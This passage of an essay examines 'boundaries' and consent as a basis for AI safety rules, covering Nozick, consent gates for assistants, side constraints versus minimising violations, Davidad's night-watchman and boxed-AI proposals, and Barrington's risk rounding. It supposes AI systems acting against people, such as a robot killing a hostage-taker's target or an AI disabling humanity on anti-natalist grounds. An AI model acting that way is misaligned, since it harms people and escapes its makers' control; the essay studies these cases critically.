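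Checking that consent is valid takes more than observing a yes, however. Nobody can tell a patient everything about an operation, so the surgeon has to choose the facts that matter, and a slight risk to the voice matters much more to a singer than to most people. Whether an offer puts undue pressure on someone depends partly on how much she dislikes the alternatives. For an unconscious patient, we have little to go on except what she would have wanted.

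One participant in the discussion of membranes and safety thought the main task was to derive a being's implied rules about which interactions are acceptable, and suggested the immune system as a comparison. The participant didn't expect this to remove the need for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, but considered boundaries a necessary part of defining it. Another participant wanted to give every individual meaningful influence over which preferences an AI adopts about them. This would be a sort of consent to the AI's goals, and the rule is explicitly about preferences.

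So the robot probably doesn't need a complete account of the woman's values, but it does need some knowledge of her preferences, at least when somebody might have manipulated her or when she can't answer.

### Crossing first and paying afterwards

Philosophers wrote about a boundary around each person long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) describes a line that encloses an area in "moral space" around an individual. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people's natural rights determine where the line runs, while others would use different criteria. Nozick writes, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." He thinks that a person may permit others to do anything to him, unless he has an obligation to a third party not to allow it. Locke would have disagreed about killing, because he thought that people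 have no right to kill themselves and so can't give that right to anyone else. The two would therefore disagree about euthanasia even if they agreed on where the patient's boundary is and whether she consented.

Nozick then asks why we shouldn't allow people to cross a boundary without permission, as long as they fully compensate the person afterwards. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the crossing. (This again requires a baseline, and Nozick says that he "shamelessly" ignores the general problems with it.)

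One of his objections is that full compensation can leave one side with all the gains from an exchange. Suppose the robot's owner would pay up to £500 for a sample of the woman's blood, and she would accept anything from £100. If they bargained, they would settle on a price in between. If the robot takes the blood while she sleeps and leaves £100 by the bed, it has fully compensated her, but the owner gets the whole £400 gain.

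Another objection is that permitting such acts makes people afraid. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm in a fall and won $2,000 might think that fair compensation. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if it happens, he will probably spend the month jumping at noises behind him. People who never get hurt will also be afraid, and nobody compensates them. This fear would be a serious drawback of letting millions of household robots cross people's boundaries and compensate them afterwards.

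Nozick doesn't want to prohibit every crossing without prior consent either. If we punished people for accidental crossings, nobody could feel secure about what they did. Asking is also sometimes impossible, because the person can't be reached or nobody knows yet who it will be. In one of his examples, the only way to communicate with someone is to operate on his brain first. In such cases he would permit some crossings, with compensation, if they don't cause fear and their benefits are great enough, but he admits he hasn't found a precise principle.

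Nozick's defence of a minimal state also uses compensation, which is supposed to make up for restricting people who never agreed to the state's authority. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation can't remedy the infringement of their procedural rights. People who never agreed to let an AI police everyone's boundaries could make a similar complaint, and paying them might not resolve it.

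Requiring consent for every crossing can also give too much power to those who refuse it. Nozick points out that, if all roads were private, someone could trap an enemy by buying the land around him and denying him permission to cross it. The woman's neighbours could do the same to her without touching her or her house.

### Permissions in computer security

Computer systems already formalize permission by recording it explicitly. Lakin's post on formalizing safety mentions object-capability systems and the principle of least privilege. In an object-capability system, a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, received from something entitled to pass that reference on. The principle of least privilege requires that each program have only the authority its task needs. Lakin suggests protecting critical computing infrastructure in this way, by giving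 a resource's encryption keys only to the processes that need to read or change it.

This makes it fairly easy to tell whether a program had permission, and nobody has to work out what the computer prefers. But the people who own and run the machine grant the permissions. A stolen key also works as well as a legitimate one, much as a virus can use a receptor the cell has for other purposes.

*Anumati* (2026) applies explicit consent to dealings between AI agents. To use another agent's services, an agent records, for each claim in the other's policy, whether it understood the claim and whether it disputes it. If it disputes only some claims, the other agent must block the services that those claims govern and keep the rest available. People also consent in parts, as when a patient accepts an operation but refuses a blood transfusion. Copying the whole scheme for patients would be risky, though,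 because a patient may tick "understood" just to finish the form.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) builds consent into the design of an AI assistant. The principal, the person the assistant serves, gives it a mandate that sets its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, and can revoke that mandate. A "consent gate" and an "action firewall" limit what the assistant may perceive and do. Neither learns, and the limits change only with explicit approval, so the assistant can't gradually train itself out of them. If it delegates a task, it can't pass on more authority than it has. It also treats an instruction as a command only if the source is authenticated and has authority over it, so it would treat text on a web page telling it to send money as evidence of a probable scam, not as a command.

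Ferreira presents this as theory, with no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well such a gate would work. The gate would have prevented some of the problems with the decision rule, since predicting that the principal would agree doesn't extend the mandate. But it enforces whatever the principal approved, even if she approved it because somebody deceived her.

Other people's consent is a further difficulty. In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant hears a colleague ask the principal for a report and starts drafting it. The principal can consent to having a microphone in the room, but can't consent for the colleague. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the general question of whose consent governs effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent. Ferreira lets several parties impose hard limits and permits only what all of them allow. This could protect the colleague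 if someone has included him among the parties.

### Who may permit what, to whom and until when

A formal account of consent needs at least a record of each permission. We could write it as

permit(h, q, a, t₀, t₁),

meaning that h permits q to do a from time t₀ until time t₁, unless h withdraws the permission earlier. The table applies this to the woman's operation and adds the conditions that make a permission valid.

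| What the account represents | In the woman's operation | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits (h) | the woman, or someone with authority to decide for her | a neighbour signs for her |
| To whom (q) | the surgical team | anyone with a scalpel uses her permission |
| What (a) | removing the tumour, without a transfusion | the surgeon removes something else |
| From when until when (t₀, t₁) | Thursday, unless she withdraws | Monday's signature still counts next year |
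| Validity | she knows the risks, can weigh them and is free to refuse | a signature obtained by deception counts |

Haklidir has proposed a similar record for robots. It lists who consents, which actions they authorise, where (down to regions of the body), during what period, with which exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. The default is that it may not, unless the person says otherwise. The record doesn't list the recipient, but a separate component tracks which robots have handed the task to which others.

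That tracking matters because a vague permission can cover acts that the person never considered. In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse. The nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, and the pharmacy robot has a bedside robot administer it three hours after the patient agreed. A risk score combines how irreversible the act is, how long ago the patient agreed, how many robots are in the chain and how vague the permission was. Giving the medicine scores 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. The weights and threshold are illustrative, but asking again when the stakes are higher or the permission is older seems sensible.

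An end date can't undo what has already happened, either. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an assistant gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The user can withdraw permission at that point, but the first restaurant still has the address.

None of these entries is a relation of conditional independence. Mutual information, for example, is symmetric, whereas a patient who permits a surgeon to cut her doesn't get permission to cut the surgeon. But the robot could use the boundary measures to detect an unusual crossing, then check whether a valid permission covers the act.

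The robot would also need defaults for crossings where nobody records consent. Friends tap each other on the shoulder without formal permission, and a nurse who sees a patient roll up her sleeve takes it as permission for the injection. People learn such conventions, which differ between families, hospitals and countries, by living with one another. A new household robot would have to learn the woman's conventions too, and it should ask her when it isn't sure.

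## Turning boundaries into a rule for an AI

Even if the household robot can tell a violation from a harmless crossing, it still needs a rule for what to do about violations. Its makers could give it a side constraint, a limit on its own acts that forbids it from ever violating anyone's boundary. Or they could give it the goal of minimising violations, whoever commits them. The two rules usually lead to the same behaviour, since a robot with either one will leave the elderly woman's nerves alone.

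### Obeying a rule and promoting it

The two rules require different actions when one violation would prevent several others. Suppose a gang has taken five hostages and will kill them unless the robot kills the woman. A robot that minimises violations kills her, because one killing is fewer than five, while a robot under a side constraint refuses, even though the five hostages will die. Nozick called minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because it allows using people as means to other people's ends.

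It can seem odd to think violations are terrible and yet refuse to commit one to prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions. As D'Alessandro (2024) explains in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the most popular answer is that such prohibitions are agent-relative, meaning they concern what each agent may do, not how the world as a whole ought to be.

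For AI, there is another reason to prefer the constraint, even if the paradox is unresolved. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, considers a system that has concluded it should kill millions of people. Either its makers would want this, or the system is misaligned. Suppose the prior probability was one in a million for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Once the system reaches that conclusion, misalignment is about a thousand times as likely as its makers wanting the killings, so a ban on such acts will almost always improve its behaviour. The argument is weaker for killing one person to save five, because people disagree about whether they would want that. But if a robot were known to make that trade, gangs would have a reason to take hostages.

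A drawback of the constraint is that it gives the robot no reason to stop anyone else from violating boundaries. Roman Leventov, the reader of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* who described the automated economy, also pointed out that most people would approve of killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin replied that the theory might need something like "minimize net boundary violations" for such a case, but he disliked how close this came to utilitarianism and left the question open.

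A strict constraint can forbid even defending the woman. If a burglar attacks her, the robot can save her by holding his arm, but he hasn't agreed to that. We could add an exception for defence, so that an attacker loses some of his protection for as long as it takes to stop him. The robot would then have to know who attacked whom, which can be hard to tell in a struggle because each person is interfering with the other. Other conflicts have no attacker. If the woman has infectious tuberculosis and wants to visit her sister's care home, locking her in violates her boundary, and letting her go endangers the residents. The side constraint permits the robot to warn the home but not to lock her in, while the goal might require it to lock her in.

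Making the rule agent-relative also leaves a gap. D'Alessandro notes that some philosophers think we should violate a few rights now if we would otherwise violate more ourselves later. A robot that expects hackers to take it over tomorrow and make it kill five people might then kill one person today to prevent those five deaths. To rule that out, the constraint has to apply to each act at the time of acting. The robot could still switch itself off or call the police.

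### The worst-off citizen

Davidad has described an AI "night-watchman" with a goal instead of a side constraint. The name comes from political theory, where it refers to a minimal state that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The AI's utility is the minimum, over all citizens, of a score for how far their boundaries are violated. If vᵢ is zero when citizen i's boundary is intact and grows as the violation gets worse, we can write this as

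U = minᵢ (−vᵢ) = −maxᵢ vᵢ.

Because of the minus sign, a worse violation gets a lower score, so the minimum is the score of whoever has suffered the worst violation. The night-watchman tries to make that violation less severe, regardless of how many people suffer lesser ones.

Let level 10 be death and level 9 blindness. The table compares the night-watchman's utility with a simple total of all violations.

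| Outcome | Total of violations | Night-watchman's utility |
|---|---|---|
| One person at level 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Five people at level 10 | 50 | −10 |
| A million people at level 9 | 9,000,000 | −9 |
| Eight billion people at level 10 | 80,000,000,000 | −10 |

The night-watchman would rather have a million people blinded than one person killed. This drawback comes with an attractive feature, which is that no number of small benefits to other people can justify doing something terrible to one. An AI that only added up violations would kill one person to spare enough others a headache.

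The last row is worse. D'Alessandro objects that some deontological theories don't add up harms to different people, so a catastrophe can't count as uniquely bad under them. The same objection applies here, because the night-watchman is indifferent between one killing and the death of everybody on Earth. The problem would also arise on an average day, when more than a thousand people are murdered. If the night-watchman can't prevent all of these murders, its utility is −10 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prevent the ones it can.

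A standard fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst violation, then the third-worst, and so on. The AI would then prefer one killing to five, and five to extinction. It would also kill the woman to save the hostages, and it would still have the million people blinded.

We could instead raise each violation's level to a power p and add up the results. With p = 1 this is the plain sum, and as p grows the worst violations dominate. The AI prefers the million blinded people to the one killed only when p is above about 131, the point at which (10/9)ᵖ reaches a million. Somebody has to choose p and decide that blindness is a 9. Davidad's measure of piercing can't supply the levels, since it can assign the same number of bits to restoring someone's hearing as to killing her.

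All of these formulas would agree if the AI could reduce every violation to zero, but some violation will usually be unavoidable, so the choice between them usually matters.

### Small risks

Every real boundary leaks a little, and nearly everything the robot does could hurt someone. It may scald the woman when it boils a kettle, or hit a pedestrian when it drives her to hospital. As D'Alessandro points out, a ban on any act with a nonzero chance of serious harm would leave an AI unable to act. One could permit acts whose risk is below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the AI choose between two forbidden acts, such as one that kills a thousand people and one that kills everybody.

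Barrington proposes a way to keep absolute prohibitions while allowing for risk. Each act gets one score for how far it is expected to violate the AI's duties, and another for how much good it is expected to do. The AI rounds the first score to the nearest multiple of some number n and picks the act with the lowest rounded score. It uses the second score only to break ties.

Suppose that killing one person counts as 1 and that n is 0.0001, so anything below 0.00005 rounds to zero. If the drive to hospital has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian, its expected violation is 0.0000001. This rounds to zero, so the robot may drive if the trip does enough good. An experiment with the same chance of killing a billion people has an expected violation of 100, so the robot must not run it when it has a harmless alternative. A rule that ignored all sufficiently small probabilities would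 treat the drive and the experiment alike.

Rounding has a loophole, which Barrington acknowledges. An agent can split a forbidden risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. A robot that takes a 0.00004 risk of killing someone a hundred times a day has about a 77% chance of killing at least one person within a year. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risk. That could work for one robot, although after a few years it might hardly be able to do ordinary tasks such as boiling a kettle. It doesn't help with a million robots that each take one such risk a day, because together they would kill about forty people daily. Their makers would need a risk budget for the whole fleet, and no fact about boundaries determines how large it should be.

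More strangely, this sort of AI may be better off not knowing something. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Suppose a 1% risk of killing someone is permissible. Then Ronnie should pull the trigger, because he might save many people. But if he knew where the bullet was, he should not pull it, because he would either certainly kill her or frighten her for nothing.

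This violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that if you should do something whatever the answer to a question, you should do it even if you don't know the answer. Barrington thinks the violation is reasonable for an agent that cares about its duties as well as outcomes. That may be right, but a robot built this way would sometimes have a reason not to look in the chamber, and its makers would probably want it to look.

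### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Davidad's case for a rule based on boundaries depends on a claim that davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, made in December 2022. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis holds that there is a set of features of finite trajectories in a world-model such that

- (a) humans can understand the features,
- (b) we can be reasonably confident that if all of them are near 0, existential safety is highly probable, and
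- (c) it is feasible, with high probability, to get all of them to 0 using scientifically accessible technologies.

The world-model is a formal description of the world that people can use to check an AI's plans. A finite trajectory is a course of events of limited length in that model. A feature gives each trajectory a number, with 0 as the ideal. Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity doesn't die out or permanently lose its future.

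Davidad was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries, so boundary violations are his candidates for the features. The hypothesis itself doesn't mention boundaries, so if these candidates fail, another set of features might still work. Even a perfect definition of a boundary wouldn't show that respecting boundaries keeps humanity safe.

Clauses (b) and (c) are in tension because a longer and stricter list makes safety more likely but also makes it harder to get every feature to 0. This is the same dilemma as in the discussion of membranes and safety, where a condition on the membrane will be either too weak or too strict. For example, one ban allows the lie about the woman's daughter, but a stricter one blocks her tea.

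The best reply is that the dilemma concerns conditions that refer only to the membrane. The hypothesis also allows features that refer to what is inside, such as a peanut allergy, or to what is outside, such as lead in the water. But each such feature takes the list further from conditional independence, and nobody has yet produced a list that plausibly satisfies both clauses.

Leventov objects more generally that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. In his view, ethics is a style of behaviour that can be described in many frameworks, perhaps infinitely many, from neural dynamics to evolutionary game theory, and none of them completely covers the others. One can also divide the world into systems in countless ways, and the interests of these systems conflict at several levels. He doesn't expect a single rule to capture all of this, but he thinks that boundaries can be formalised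 and that different theories would usually put them in nearly the same place.

One can accept most of this and still believe the hypothesis, because it requires only a high probability of existential safety, and a finite list might achieve that without capturing all of ethics. A finite building code prevents most collapses even though it doesn't cover everything that makes a good house. But engineers have been able to learn from many collapses, and an AI's makers may have no chance to learn from an extinction. Leventov's automated economy is also a counterexample to any list that contains only prohibitions on crossing boundaries, so a supporter has to add something to cover it.

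D'Alessandro argues that moral rules can be dangerous even when an AI follows them faithfully. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting her. Anyone who is born will suffer some harm, so on this view having children looks wrong unless the benefits are much larger than the harms. Some versions of the argument appeal instead to the fact that nobody consents to being born. An AI that accepted either argument might try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing. If it also expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, it might disable the ten billion or so people alive to avoid helping them do so.

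A rule against violating boundaries seems less exposed to this, because someone who hasn't been conceived has no boundary to violate. D'Alessandro allows that libertarian deontology, which is based on self-ownership and is the view closest to the boundary proposal, may avoid at least some of these problems. But it has trouble with other cases, such as a monopolist who buys up all of some vital resource or a hobbyist who engineers a deadly virus in his garage. To stop the hobbyist, the AI would have to interfere with him before he had crossed anyone's boundary.

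As a further safeguard, Davidad would keep a superintelligent system in a box and take from it only plans for bounded tasks over limited periods, after verifying that the plans meet safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries. Barrington similarly suggests having one module look for valuable acts and another veto those that carry too much risk of violating a duty. A boxed system with a short task has little opportunity to campaign against childbirth. But much of that safety comes from the box and the checker, and would remain even if the criteria had nothing to do with boundaries.

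### Boundaries as coordination points

Critch has a different reason to expect a rule based on boundaries to work. He conjectures that agents with very different interests might converge on it by themselves. A boundary would then serve as a coordination point, an option that each party chooses because it expects the others to choose it.

Suppose two neighbours both want a strip of land worth 1 to each of them. They can split it or fight for all of it, each losing 0.1 in the fight. If they are equally strong, fighting gives each of them 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, so any split that gives each more than 0.4 is better for both. There are many such splits, and the neighbours could disagree about which to choose. If a stream runs near the middle, they may both accept it as the border because both can see it.

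Now suppose one neighbour is an AI that would win the fight 95% of the time. It can expect 0.85 from fighting, so it won't accept the stream as the border. The human expects to lose 0.05 by fighting, so even getting no land would be better. Peace is still possible, but the AI will get between 0.85 and 1 of the land, and the human may end up with none.

Critch offered the conjecture as speculation, and nobody appears to have published a proof of any version of it. A useful theorem would have to show that different agents find the same boundaries, which requires them to divide the world in similar ways. It would also have to cover parties of very unequal strength, for whom the incentive to respect a boundary is weakest.

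In "Acausal normalcy" (2023), Critch extended the idea to agents who never meet and can only reason about what the others would do. He wrote that values about respecting boundaries are "probably pretty normal" among such agents, though he called this only a start on an answer. Davidad doesn't rely on such values. He lists as a core problem that humans can't be full parties to a bargain over values between superintelligent systems. His answer is the box, which is meant to work even if the AI never values humans for their own sake.

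### Two workshops and a research programme

In 2024 Lakin and others organised two workshops to develop these ideas. At the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, participants explored what people might want from a definition. The four-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop brought in people with stronger mathematical backgrounds to make design decisions and build a concrete model.

The participants didn't agree on a definition of a violation. On the first day of the second workshop, one group looked for a way to track gliders, which are patterns that move across a grid while its cells stay in place. This is a simple version of the problem of following a moving agent. The next morning, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, and the participants agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. One group then tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, the principle that a controller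 needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Several participants published write-ups.

The most useful result for a safety rule may be a distinction between two things people call boundaries. One separates an agent's body from its environment. The other is the range of conditions in which the agent does well, which participants suggested calling its "margins". A robot can keep out of the woman's body and still push her outside her margins by letting the flat get too cold. A rule about the bodily boundary restricts what the robot does to her, while a rule about margins is closer to a goal for her wellbeing.

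In March 2024 Davidad added a note to his original post saying that Safeguarded AI, his programme thesis for ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had made it largely outdated. One of the workshop's organisers hoped that the programme would let scientists combine many scientific models, and that a violation specified in one model could then be reliably identified in another. There is no public sign that the programme has adopted such a definition. The newest post in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, a collection by Lakin (writing as Chipmonk), is about two years old, but the collection includes only some of his work.

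### Night-watchmen for states and stars

Work on the idea of an AI that only keeps the peace has continued without using conditional independence. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) proposes that the leading powers jointly build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, and give it the narrow job of preventing wars and other large catastrophes. He learned after writing the proposal that davidad and Eric Drexler had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

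The night-watchman's job covers invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences that might overpower it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night-watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If the warning had no effect, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anybody. The police would still handle individual murders. This is nearly the reverse of davidad's utility function, which gives a single murder as much weight as a genocide.

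The boundaries here are mainly national borders, and the great powers would negotiate which of them to protect. Neyman thinks the powers might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to agree, though he would regret this. For unclear cases, he suggests having a panel of humans or AIs decide, or instructing the night-watchman to do what a fair bargain between the powers would produce. Changing the night-watchman's duties would require a consensus of the major powers. The boundaries would therefore roughly reflect each power's strength, much as in the example of the strip of land.

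Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea to space settlement. A government on Earth can punish crimes after they happen, but news of a conquest in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. Every probe sent to another star would therefore carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, strong enough to overpower anyone in the new colony. It would enforce a short code that protects property rights and forbids anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering, but would otherwise leave the colonists to govern themselves.

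Forethought accepts that this could lock in a bad code for a very long time, and that a single bug could affect every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce the second danger but make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere means a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With a hundred designs, it is practically impossible that all are flawed, but there is a 63% chance that at least one is, and one rogue colony might be enough to destroy the rest.

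A nightwatchman also has to cross boundaries to protect them. It might have to monitor every large industrial facility around a star and audit how people use their computers. It couldn't do its job under a strict side constraint against looking inside anyone's boundary without consent. Forethought wants the monitoring to serve only the narrow code, and thinks that provably secure AI systems could eventually guarantee this. Without that guarantee, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.
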